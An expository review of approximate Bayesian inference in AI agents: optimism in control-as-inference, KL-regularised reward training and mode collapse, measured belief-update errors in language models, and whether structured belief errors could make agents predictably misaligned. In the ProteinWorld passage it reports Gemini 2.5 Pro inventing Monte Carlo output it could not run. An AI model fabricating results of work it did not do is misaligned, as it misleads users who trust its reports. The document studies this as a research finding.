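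An agent could repeat the inference for each new decision, but this would use up much of the computation that approximation saved. In *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks*, Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) instead keep the approximate posterior and correct its predictions afterwards to favour decisions with high utility. The correction works with any inference method and leaves the original belief available for other uses. However, it requires the utilities to be specified, and an agent that meets unfamiliar situations may not know in advance which rare outcomes will matter.

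## How planning by inference produces optimism and narrow strategies

The agents described so far formed a belief and then chose an action. *Control as inference* merges these steps. The agent assumes that it will succeed, then infers which actions it must have taken. This lets engineers use any inference method as a planner. But assuming success also makes the agent expect good luck, so it can choose bad gambles even when its inference is exact. Closely related mathematics describes how developers train language models by reward, and is relevant to why the trained models often give the same kind of answer repeatedly.

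### Assuming success

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds a yes-or-no variable called "optimality" to every step of a plan. If the agent takes action a in state s and receives reward r(s, a), the variable is true with probability exp(r(s, a)). A probability cannot exceed one, so the rewards must be zero or negative, but subtracting the largest possible reward from all of them achieves this without changing the plan. Bayes' rule then gives

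p(trajectory | success at every step) ∝ p(trajectory) × exp(total reward),

where a trajectory is a whole sequence of states and actions.

Planning by inference works well when the outcome of each action is certain. If all feasible plans start out equally probable, a plan whose total reward is 2 higher than another's becomes e², or about 7.4, times as probable. The agent favours better plans without always choosing the best one, and multiplying all the rewards by a constant greater than 1 makes it more selective.

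Planning by inference can make an agent too optimistic when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the agent can take a sure reward of 1 or enter a lottery that pays 3 or −5 with equal probability. The lottery's mean is −1, so the agent should refuse it. But an agent that plans by exact inference compares the averages of exp(reward), which are e¹ = 2.72 for the sure reward and (e³ + e⁻⁵)/2 = 10.05 for the lottery. It therefore values the lottery at ln 10.05 = 2.31. If both actions start out equally likely, it enters the lottery with probability 10.05 / 12.76, or 79%.

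The inference is correct. If the agent succeeded, it probably did enter the lottery and win. But the agent can choose only to enter, not to win. Given that it entered and succeeded, the posterior probability of a win is 99.97%, while the real chance of winning is 50%.

In general, the value of an action under this method is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp V(next state)],

where V is the value of the state that follows. The best outcome dominates the average. Changing the lottery's loss from 5 to five million would leave its value at 2.31. A one-in-a-million chance of winning 20, with nothing otherwise, would be worth 6.2, although its mean is 0.00002. An agent that relies on a few samples would usually make the opposite mistake and ignore such a prize.

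### Holding luck fixed

The variational form of the problem shows where the optimism comes from. The agent looks for the distribution q over actions and outcomes that maximises

E_q[total reward] − KL(q‖p),

where p describes how events unfold without the assumption of success. This is the ELBO again. If q makes a win almost certain, the lottery's expected reward rises from −1 to almost 3, and the divergence from a fair coin adds a penalty of ln 2, or 0.69. The difference is the value of 2.31. The agent plans as if it could buy good luck at a price.

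Levine's remedy is to restrict q to distributions in which every outcome keeps its true probability, so the agent can adjust only its actions. The lottery's value returns to −1, and the agent enters it 12% of the time instead of 79%. Its average reward rises from −0.57 to 0.76. If the rewards were multiplied by ten, this agent would almost never enter the lottery, while the optimistic agent would enter it almost every time.

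The restricted q leads to the better choice even though it is a poor approximation of the exact posterior by the usual measure (a reverse KL of 1.42 nats). The exact posterior describes what the agent probably did, assuming things went well, but a planner needs to know how things will go if it acts.

### When optimism helps

Holding luck fixed gives the agent no reason to investigate what it doesn't know. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) illustrates this with a bandit problem. Suppose there are 100 actions, of which one gives a reward of 1, another 98 give 0.999, and the last gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability. The agent should try the unknown action at once, because a bad result gives it 3 less than the best known action for a single round, while a good result lets it get 1 more in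 every later round.

Control as inference uses only the unknown action's average reward, which is 0, so the agent chooses that action about 0.4% of the time and takes around 270 rounds, on average, to try it once. Multiplying the rewards by five makes the agent more selective and raises that average to about 14,600 rounds. O'Donoghue and colleagues calculated a total expected regret of 1.5 for the optimal strategy and 2 for Thompson sampling, however many actions there are. For soft Q-learning, a standard algorithm based on control as inference, regret grows in proportion to the number of actions even at the best setting. Soft Q-learning also scaled badly, with both tables of values and small neural networks, on a task in which the agent finds a reward only by moving right at every step across a grid.

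The proposed remedy, *K-learning*, averages exp(value) over the agent's uncertainty about what each action is worth. With the rewards multiplied by five, the agent would choose the unknown action 43% of the time. The same kind of average overvalued the lottery, but it is useful here because the unknown action has one fixed value. The agent learns that value by trying the action, so it loses reward to optimism only once. The lottery is a new toss every time, so optimism about it loses the agent an average of 2 in every round it plays.

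O'Donoghue and colleagues concede that algorithms based on control as inference are often easy to build and can perform extremely well where exploration is not the bottleneck. They also accept the framework as a way to understand the structure of some algorithms, as long as nobody mistakes its "posterior" for the agent's real probability that an action is best. In *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023) work with the real probability instead. It is intractable to compute, so they derive a variational approximation and prove that the resulting agent explores efficiently.

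### Reward training as Bayesian updating

A language model that writes an answer faces no lottery over its own words, because the text consists of exactly the tokens it picks. Its reward training can still produce narrow behaviour. Developers start from a *reference model* π_ref, which has usually learned to imitate text, and train a *policy* π, a new version of the model, to maximise

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

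Here y is an output and r(y) is its reward, such as a score that predicts human approval, or 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The coefficient β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. This method is called *KL-regularised reinforcement learning*.

To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging gives r(y) = β log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this into J, the terms in π_ref cancel and leave

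J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

Since Z doesn't depend on π, the best policy is π* itself. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets π* as a posterior. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the likelihood, and maximising J is variational inference. Without the penalty, the best policy would produce only the highest-scoring outputs, even if the reward were perfect. This interpretation also separates developers' failure to specify the right target from training's failure to reach it.

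The Bayesian reading is an idealisation. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training early, and expresses doubt that the formal result covers early stopping.

For any two outputs, Z cancels and

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] × exp([r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β).

With β at 0.01, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the preference for the better output by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. At 0.001, another common setting, the factor is about 10⁴³. A KL penalty keeps every output's probability above zero, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that the penalty therefore prevents collapse. However, a probability of one in 10⁴³ gives little practical protection.

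### Does reverse KL cause the loss of diversity?

Reward training on problems with checkable answers usually makes a model's first attempt more accurate. But when both models get many attempts, the trained model often solves fewer problems than the reference model. Researchers measure this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) identify the reverse-KL penalty as a primary cause of this loss of variety. They built a model that answered database questions in five styles, trained it further by reward, and sampled 32 answers to each question. After training with a reverse-KL penalty, the model gave most answers in a single style. A forward-KL penalty, KL(π_ref‖π), preserved much more of the variety.

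Their larger experiments show that reverse KL cannot be the whole explanation. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on database questions from the Bird collection, then tested it on other Bird questions, on a different collection called Spider, and on mathematics.

| Training | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, 8 to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
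| No KL penalty (GRPO) | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| No KL penalty (DAPO) | 69.0% | 76.7% | 52.6% |
| Reverse KL | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |

Models trained with two standard algorithms, GRPO and DAPO, without any KL penalty lost coverage, and on Bird they lost more than the model trained with the reverse-KL penalty. Forward KL did no better than reverse KL on Bird but much better on the unfamiliar tasks. Its advantage may not come from the direction of the divergence alone, because the method also keeps training the model on correct answers saved from the reference model, which Li and colleagues describe as rehearsal.

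Forward KL is not always more accurate than reverse KL. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL worked better for mathematical reasoning in a small Qwen model, probably because forward KL kept the outputs too random.

### A target that is already narrow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the problem lies in the target π*. Reverse KL made a single Gaussian drop one of the lost hiker's two paths because a Gaussian has only one peak. A language model can represent many peaks, and a sufficiently flexible model reaches its target under either direction of KL, so if the target is narrow, successful training produces a narrow model.

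Replacing the penalty with forward KL changes the target to

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / [Λ − r(y)],

where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Training then no longer minimises a KL divergence to π*, so the usual intuition that forward KL covers every peak need not apply. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that this target, too, concentrates on the best strategy when the reward gap is large compared with β.

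The two targets can still differ greatly. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability, their rewards are 1 and 0.9, and β is 0.01. The answer with the lower reward has a probability of 0.005% under reverse KL and 4.8% under forward KL. If the rewards are equal, however, both targets keep the reference model's ratio between the answers. For example, if the reference model uses one correct method one-fifteenth as often as another, that method remains one-fifteenth as common for any value of β.

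GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by rewarding a small language model equally for printing 1 or 2. With the ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up producing a single answer, usually 1, which the reference model already favoured. They then gave every good answer y a reward of

r(z) + β log [π_ref(z) / π_ref(y)],

where z is the good answer that the reference model finds most probable. The added term cancels the reference model's preferences, so the target gives all good answers equal probability. Many runs then produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

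The experiment shows that a different target can preserve diversity, but it is weaker evidence that the original target caused the collapse. The original target keeps the reference model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so it cannot explain why some runs settled on 2, the less probable answer. KL-regularised training is also not always narrow. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a reward for which the optimum is exactly a mixture of two Gaussians.

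### A target out of reach

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that when correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the exact target π* approaches the *filtered model* as β shrinks to zero. The filtered model is the distribution obtained by sampling from the reference model and discarding every wrong answer. If the reference model is right 20% of the time, the filtered model makes each correct answer five times as probable. For any β, π* makes no correct answer less probable than it was under the reference model, so reaching π* could not reduce pass@k on the training problems. If pass@k falls on those problems, training must have missed π*. A fall on new problems could also come from the way the network generalises.

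Dymetman blames the combination of a small β with a network that cannot represent the filtered model. He gives an example with five possible outputs. The reference model assigns 10%, 22% and 18% to three correct answers and 25% to each of two wrong ones. Suppose training can reach only two policies. One is close to the filtered model but is wrong 7% of the time. The other is wrong only 2% of the time but gives 88% of its probability to a single correct answer. The narrow policy's advantage in J is

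0.05 − 0.78β,

so training prefers it whenever β is below about 0.064. Reducing β to eliminate the last few errors therefore favours the narrow policy.

On this account reverse KL does matter, but through KL(π‖π*), which measures the distance to the target, rather than through the penalty KL(π‖π_ref). Dymetman suggests minimising forward KL to the filtered model instead, which means training on the reference model's correct answers. Li and colleagues' method does this on problems that the reference model has mostly mastered, so their results are consistent with his explanation as well as their own. His evidence consists of proofs and toy examples, which do not show how much of the loss in large models has this cause.

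*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead argues that maximising expected reward causes the collapse and that the KL penalty only opposes it. This fits the losses Li and colleagues found without any KL penalty. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the same losses to reverse KL, arguing that ordinary reward training implicitly minimises reverse KL to a target containing only the highest-scoring output. But training towards a single-output target would narrow the results under either direction of KL.

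The best explanation for narrow strategies probably depends on the reward. If good answers have slightly different scores, a small β makes the target distribution itself narrow. If all correct answers score the same, the target preserves their proportions, so the narrowness more likely comes from failing to reach the target.

### Narrow behaviour without narrow belief

A model that always gives the same answer may still be uncertain whether it is right. Suppose a patient's notes make a bacterial infection 60% likely and a viral one 40% likely, and the reference model names each cause in those proportions. Developers then train the model with a reward of 1 for naming the right cause. The expected rewards are 0.6 and 0.4, so with β at 0.01 the optimal policy answers "bacterial" more than 700 million times as often as "viral". Someone who took the frequencies of the model's answers as its confidence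 would conclude that it was certain, although the training does not require its 60% estimate to change.

The lost hiker's rescuer, by contrast, had a narrow belief and would refuse even an easy search to the west. A model that outputs only the bacterial cause but still assigns a 40% probability to a viral one could sensibly recommend a cheap test for the virus. Narrow behaviour can still keep a belief wrong, as it did for the commuter who never tried the detour.

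## What belief errors have been measured in language models

A model that always answers "bacterial" when asked what caused an infection may still give a virus a 40% chance, so researchers need more than its answer to measure its belief. Most ask the model to state a probability. Some read the probability it gives to a particular next token, such as "Yes". Others decode a belief from the model's internal activity with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of that activity fitted to predict some hidden fact. These measurements can disagree, and there is no special reason to treat any one of them as what the model really believes. *BASIL* (2025), for example, defines a belief as the probability that a model reports, without assuming that any internal state matches it.

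Tests can establish the size of a language model's error and often its direction, but which approximation caused it usually remains a conjecture. Engineers know why a particle filter loses hypotheses because they wrote the filter, but nobody wrote the procedure a large language model uses to weigh evidence. If a model answers 64% when the exact posterior is 97%, its attention may have averaged pieces of evidence that it should have added, its training may have made its answers less extreme, or it may have made an arithmetic error.

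### Odds that change between conversations

In October 2026, Filbry and colleagues tested whether language models state coherent probabilities. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B about future events in 30 scenarios. Ten scenarios tested each of three rules: the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to one, an event cannot become more probable when the question sets a stricter threshold, and two wordings of the same question must get the same answer.

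With each question in a separate conversation, almost every combination of model and rule allowed a Dutch book in over half of the scenarios. Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not, which add up to 123%. It also gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October, but an 80% chance of controlling at least 75%.

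When the related questions came in one conversation, violations fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. The models could then see their earlier answers, so a model that had just answered 35% could subtract that from 100% to get 65% for the opposite outcome. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the elementary rules but don't keep the same set of beliefs across conversations.

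Noise may explain much of the incoherence across conversations, because the test counts any deviation and the team sampled the answers with some randomness. Suppose a model's answers are coherent on average, but each one is exactly right only half the time, 5 points too high a quarter of the time and 5 points too low a quarter of the time. Two independent answers about an event and its negation would then add up to one only 37.5% of the time, so the model would fail most such scenarios through noise alone. The published examples include much larger gaps, but they are illustrations and don't show the typical size. The test therefore shows that the stated probabilities are unreliable, but not that they err in a predictable direction.

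Even within one conversation, a model may have no fixed belief unless the text contains it. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told models to secretly pick one of ten items and then answer yes-or-no questions about it. After every answer, they asked in a separate copy of the conversation which item the model had picked. GPT-4o changed its choice in 43% of turns when the items were numbers and in 23% when they were named things, and at least once in every game. Yet its visible answers never contradicted each other. Possibly the model had never picked an item, so each check made it choose again from those that still fitted its answers. The models tested, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, are now old. *From Drift to Coherence* instead tests whether a model's beliefs drift as it generates more answers, and reports early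 drift that later settles.

### Animals and invented proteins

Filbry and colleagues also tested how models update their beliefs. In 20 Questions, the model asks yes-or-no questions to identify an animal. After each answer, it rates how well every animal on its current list fits all the answers so far. The researchers compared these ratings with the result of applying Bayes' rule to the model's own probabilities for the individual answers, which tests whether the model's judgments are consistent with each other.

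ProteinWorld, a task the team invented, has an external right answer. Each problem describes eight fictional classes of protein, the probability distributions of their attributes, and six possible experiments. The model chooses experiments, sees the results and states a probability for each class. It cannot have memorised the answers, because a program makes up the names and numbers for each world.

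Five models (Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4, Gemma 4 31B and 26B, and Qwen 3.6 35B) attempted both tasks without writing out any reasoning before giving their probabilities. After only a few results, their beliefs were far from the exact posterior. By the end, the probability they gave to the true answer was at least 30 percentage points below a Bayesian agent's, and in 20 Questions the weaker models' success fell close to zero. The gap reflects worse experiments as well as bad updating, because the Bayesian agent chose its own experiments and a model with bad beliefs tends to choose less informative ones.

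In a smaller problem with four classes, the exact posterior after one measurement was 96.7% for one class and 3.3% for another. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave them 64.3% and 35.7%. It ranked the two classes correctly but gave odds of less than 2 to 1 instead of 29 to 1. In log-odds, it used about a sixth of the evidence. On other problems, the stronger models gave the leading class too much probability, so their errors had no single direction.

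With reasoning turned on, Gemma gave exactly 96.7% and 3.3%. All three models with a reasoning mode (the two Gemmas and Qwen 3.6) stayed close to the exact posterior throughout the simple version of ProteinWorld, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian agent's success. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or answers cut short when a model used up its reasoning budget. Reasoning also helped in 20 Questions, where Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

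In the hard version of ProteinWorld, the attributes depend on one another in complicated ways, so no formula gives the posterior and the model has to approximate it. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this and described a suitable Monte Carlo procedure. Without any way to run code, however, it made up the output. When Filbry and colleagues told it not to simulate, it reasoned roughly from the attributes' average values instead. On one problem with four classes, it gave these answers:

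| Protein class | Reference posterior | Invented simulation | Told not to simulate | Able to run code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 10% | 55% | 37% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 1% | 45% | 21% |
| Luminase | 16% | 4% | 0% | 15% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 85% | 0% | 27% |

A summary of Gemini's reasoning when it was told not to simulate shows the approximation it used, which is rarely visible. One experiment had come out negative, a result with roughly a one-in-six chance if the protein was Somatoplexin. Gemini treated the result as practically impossible for both Somatoplexin and Luminase, so it discarded two classes that together had a 42% chance of including the correct one. An agent that used this posterior as its next prior could never recover them.

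Once Gemini could run Python, it wrote a correct simulation with a million samples per class, and its success matched the Bayesian agent's across the hard problems. Unlike models that invent output, Gemma 4 31B recognised that it could not run code and went straight to a numerical approximation.

None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, and Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 date from 2024. Newer models may not share the failures, but the successes with reasoning and code probably carry over to them. Earlier software for 20 Questions used the model only to estimate the probability of single answers, and the software did the rest of the updating. Filbry and colleagues found that the three reasoning models do about as well without this help.

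### Limits of reasoning and size

Reasoning seems to improve how language models use evidence more than how they search for it. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) found that reasoning made models' inferences more like people's, but only narrowed the gap between models and people in how they chose what to sample.

Models also make errors when revising their beliefs. *AGM-Bench* tested seven models on 2,400 artificial revision problems. Over repeated revisions, the models kept information that later messages had retracted and dropped beliefs that the new information did not affect. Two models trained to reason, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better than ordinary chat models on a single revision but got worse faster over a series.

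*BayesBench* (Samanta, 2026) tested seven models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters on evidence that arrived over several turns. The larger models were better at inferring hidden quantities, and their updates occasionally matched the Bayesian posterior, but their better inferences did not reliably lead to better predictions.

The prompt can change how a model updates, so a bias measured with one prompt may not appear with another. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models evidence from historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The models played the court and received the evidence in three instalments, with either the most or the least incriminating items first. Without instructions on how to update, large models behaved roughly like Bayesians, although the order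 of the evidence still had some effect. Small models did worse. When the prompt contained an equation for a biased way of updating, such as staying too close to the prior, large models could follow it.

### When a worse update gives a better answer

Departing from Bayes' rule can improve a model's answers. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of getting a model to update on evidence. They measured the *information processing gap*, which is how far a model's update deviates from the one Bayes' rule would give using the model's own priors and likelihoods. Some methods produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to rely on a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often did better on the task.

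A model that violates Bayes' rule can be more accurate than one that follows it, if its approximation error partly cancels its misspecification. Suppose a model assigns a disease a 50% probability and treats two symptoms as independent, each favouring the disease by 4 to 1. Bayes' rule then gives odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the second symptom nearly always accompanies the first, it adds almost no evidence, and the correct answer is about 80%. An answer of 85% would be closer to correct than 94%, even though it is inconsistent with the model's own assumptions.

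Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world are misspecified. Making such a model obey Bayes' rule without correcting its likelihoods could make its answers worse. The 20 Questions test also takes the model's own likelihoods as given, so the same caution applies there.

### Updates that shrink during a game

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, May 2026) found that models' belief updates can start at the right size and later become too small. The study tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on a repeated game with two actions, a simplified form of poker, and The Chameleon, in which players try to identify an impostor who doesn't know the secret word. In each game, the model had to infer something hidden, such as the opponent's strategy or card. The readings of linear probes were more accurate than the models'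 statements in four of five comparisons.

Sobotka and colleagues measured updating with the *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* from *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025). This coefficient is the correlation between the changes in a model's log-odds and the changes that Bayes' rule prescribes. For example, if one type of opponent plays action A 70% of the time and another plays it 30% of the time, each A should add ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, to the log-odds of the first type, whether it comes in round 2 or round 12.

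In the repeated game, the belief updates decoded from Llama were about the right size in early rounds but too small later. The other models and games showed a similar decline. The coefficient for decoded beliefs fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the repeated game and by turn 3 of the other two games. Stated beliefs, which were less Bayesian to begin with, also became less coherent.

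Shrinking updates give early evidence too much weight, like the primacy effect in people who judged blurred images, but the cause may be different. If a model averages its evidence instead of adding it up, the tenth observation gets only a tenth of the weight. Misspecification could also shrink the updates, because a model that wrongly treats the opponent's moves as dependent on one another would discount later moves. Part of the decline may come from the probe, since a probe fitted to imperfect activity may not track a belief to extreme odds.

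Llama 3.1 70B also underused evidence in a poker study. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 of the model's stated beliefs about an opponent's hand. These were slightly closer to the probabilities based on the cards alone than to those based on the opponent's actions as well. The model also showed severe base-rate neglect. A network of limited capacity could make both errors at once, because a penalty on its weights reduces the influence of both the prior and the evidence.

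The models also made poor use of their inferences. For the repeated game, Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best reply to each decoded belief. That reply would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama's play closed only 34% of the gap between random and optimal play, and the best reply to its decoded belief would have closed 96% of the remaining gap.

The team then altered the models' internal activity along the direction the probe associated with a different belief. In the repeated game, this shifted the models' play in the direction the new belief implied in about 70% of trials (chance is 50%). For gpt-oss 20B in poker, the result was close to chance. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' actions much more but did not consistently raise their payoffs.

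A probe can find information in a model that the model does not use. The payoff results therefore show that better play was possible, but not that the model believed one thing and did another. But the models also failed to make full use of the beliefs they stated. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a model's choices can fit its stated beliefs even when those beliefs break the laws of probability. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether a model's beliefs are coherent and whether it acts on them.

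### Training models to update

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to improve how models update their beliefs by training them to imitate a Bayesian program. Two members of the team describe the task in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026). In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then learns which one the user wanted. The model has to infer how much the user cares about departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The Bayesian program reached 81% accuracy by the last round. Models without special training did much worse, and many stopped improving after the first round.

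The team fine-tuned models on two kinds of examples. In *oracle teaching*, the assistant always recommends the flight the user wants. In *Bayesian teaching*, the examples contain the Bayesian program's recommendations, including its mistakes. Both helped, but Bayesian teaching consistently helped more and produced models that agreed with the program about 80% of the time. Models trained only on flights also did better at recommending hotels and at a web shopping task.

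A model can learn more from the Bayesian program's guesses, even when some are wrong, than from the correct answers, because the correct answers depend on preferences the model cannot yet know. In early rounds, the correct flight is therefore partly noise, while the program's guess follows from the evidence available so far. With enough data and capacity, training on the correct answers (oracle teaching) should also produce good inference, because it resembles the training on simulated problems that minimises forward KL. Its shortfall suggests insufficient data or training rather than a wrong target.

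In October 2026, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues examined what this training had changed inside the models, mainly using versions of Gemma 2 9B from the earlier project (*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*). The Bayesian-trained version made the same recommendation as the Bayesian program 84% of the time, and the oracle-trained version did so 69% of the time. The original model was near the chance level of one third.

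The team then used probes to decode each version's beliefs and calculated the recommendations that followed from them. For the Bayesian-trained version, these calculated recommendations matched the program's 86% of the time, barely more often than the version's own recommendations did. For the oracle-trained version, they matched 78% of the time, so its internal states contained useful information that its own recommendations did not reflect.

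Tsvilodub and colleagues also inserted activity patterns typical of particular user preferences into the models. The Bayesian-trained version had a balanced accuracy of 77% in changing or keeping its recommendation to fit the new belief. The oracle-trained version scored 52%, close to chance. Bayesian training therefore improved both the beliefs and their influence on choices, although that influence was still incomplete.

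It is less clear how far the repair generalises. Tsvilodub's team tested only the flight task, so their findings don't show whether the internal changes help elsewhere. Qiu's team found that training transferred to other tasks in which a model learns a user's preferences from repeated choices. That does not establish that the same training would improve a medical diagnosis or a scientific forecast.

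### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A model that guesses when it does not know a fact can look overconfident. One way to measure this is to take the questions the model did not answer correctly and count how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

Such a guessing rate does not measure overconfidence directly. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model faces 1,000 questions, answers the 800 on which it is 90% sure, and declines the other 200. It gets 80 answers wrong, so its guessing rate is 80 out of the 280 questions it did not answer correctly, or 29%.

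Training incentives could instead explain the high rates. If training gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", the best policy is to guess even with 1% confidence. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing is the better choice only above 50% confidence, and if it loses three points, only above 75%. A model could therefore have learned to guess while its internal probabilities remained sound. To distinguish learned guessing from faulty beliefs, researchers would need to compare the model's guesses with its confidence in them and test whether it guesses less when the penalty for a wrong answer rises.

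## Whether structured belief errors could make behaviour predictably misaligned

An agent with harmless goals can still do harm if it is wrong about the effects of its actions. If its errors are structured, someone who understands them might even be able to predict the harm. The argument has four steps:

1. The agent's approximations push its beliefs in a particular direction.
2. The agent plans with those beliefs.
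3. Training and experience do not remove the error.
4. The agent therefore does a foreseeable kind of harm, although its goals are acceptable.

The mean-field agent that refused to buy a flood barrier for a town where two rivers meet shows how a structured belief error could make behaviour predictably misaligned. Its goal was to avoid losses, but it put the chance of a flood at 0.06% instead of 15%. It is less clear whether such an error would last. If every day were like that one, the town would flood about once a week, and an agent that compared its forecasts with events would soon notice the error. Large AI systems are harder to assess, because nobody knows which approximations they use.

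### Consistent and scattered errors

The argument would fail at the start if the mistakes of capable systems were mostly random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same question many times, usually at least 30. They divided the error into squared bias (consistent error) and variance (scatter). Their main measure is

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

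When the share of a model's error due to variance is 0, the model makes the same mistake every time, and when it is 1, the model's average answer is right and all its error comes from variation between attempts. For multiple-choice questions, let y put all its probability on the correct answer, let f be the model's probabilities on one attempt, and let f̄ be their normalised geometric average over all attempts. Then bias² is KL(y‖f̄), variance is the average of KL(f̄‖f) over attempts, and their sum is the model's average logarithmic loss.

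The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. On every kind of task, errors were more incoherent where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Those questions also tended to be harder, so the team compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, split at the median length. The longer attempts were still substantially more incoherent, though about equally accurate. This does not prove that long reasoning causes incoherence, since a model may reason longer when its first ideas conflict.

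Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were just as incoherent or more so. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser moving towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Making these transformers larger reduced their bias much faster than their variance.

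Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is evidence against the argument from structured errors, but error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. For example, if squared bias falls from 0.08 to 0.01 and variance from 0.02 to 0.01, error-incoherence rises from 20% to 50%.

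The measure also compares answers with the truth rather than with the exact posterior. Suppose the evidence leaves two hypotheses equally likely, and one of them is true. An exact reasoner says 50% every time, so the measure counts all of its error as bias, with a squared bias of 0.25. A particle filter that drifts to certainty in one of the two hypotheses at random has the same squared bias plus a variance of 0.25. The measure therefore counts half of the filter's error as variance, even though its overconfidence is entirely predictable. Someone who knew the method couldn't predict which hypothesis the filter would favour, but could predict that an agent relying on it would not pay for another test.

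Random errors are also easier to remove than structured ones. Averaging up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question reduced the variance but not the bias, as theory predicts. Structured errors should therefore make up a growing share of the remaining errors in a system that checks or averages its own work. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is less useful for an agent whose actions cannot be undone.

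The models date from 2025, and the tasks had clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues expect that where developers specify the training objective badly, its gap from the intended objective will come to dominate as models improve. In their summary of the work, they say that coherent pursuit of badly chosen goals remains a problem if developers train for them. If training rewards a false belief, that belief could last for the same reason.

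### From belief to plan

Planning can enlarge an error, as it did for the robots whose planners found the plans that their world models were most wrong about. But a belief error affects behaviour only if the agent uses the belief. Llama 3.1 70B made so little use of the beliefs that researchers decoded from it during a repeated game that those beliefs alone would not have been enough to predict its moves. In systems like this, better inference might change behaviour very little, and an analyst who knew the direction of the belief error could still predict the wrong action.

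### Data that confirm a wrong model

A theorem by Blackwell and Dubins, cited in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives good reason to expect experience to correct beliefs. If an agent assigns the true environment any probability above zero, its forecasts eventually match what happens along the path it follows. The theorem does not apply to an agent that has ruled out the truth from the start, and it does not guarantee correct beliefs about actions the agent never takes.

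Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe where learning can end when every model an agent considers is wrong. The agent takes an action x and sees a consequence y. The true probabilities are Q(y | x), and each of the agent's models θ has its own version, Q_θ(y | x). If the agent takes action x in a share σ(x) of rounds, the misfit of a model is

K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) KL(Q(·|x) ‖ Q_θ(·|x)), where the sum runs over the actions.

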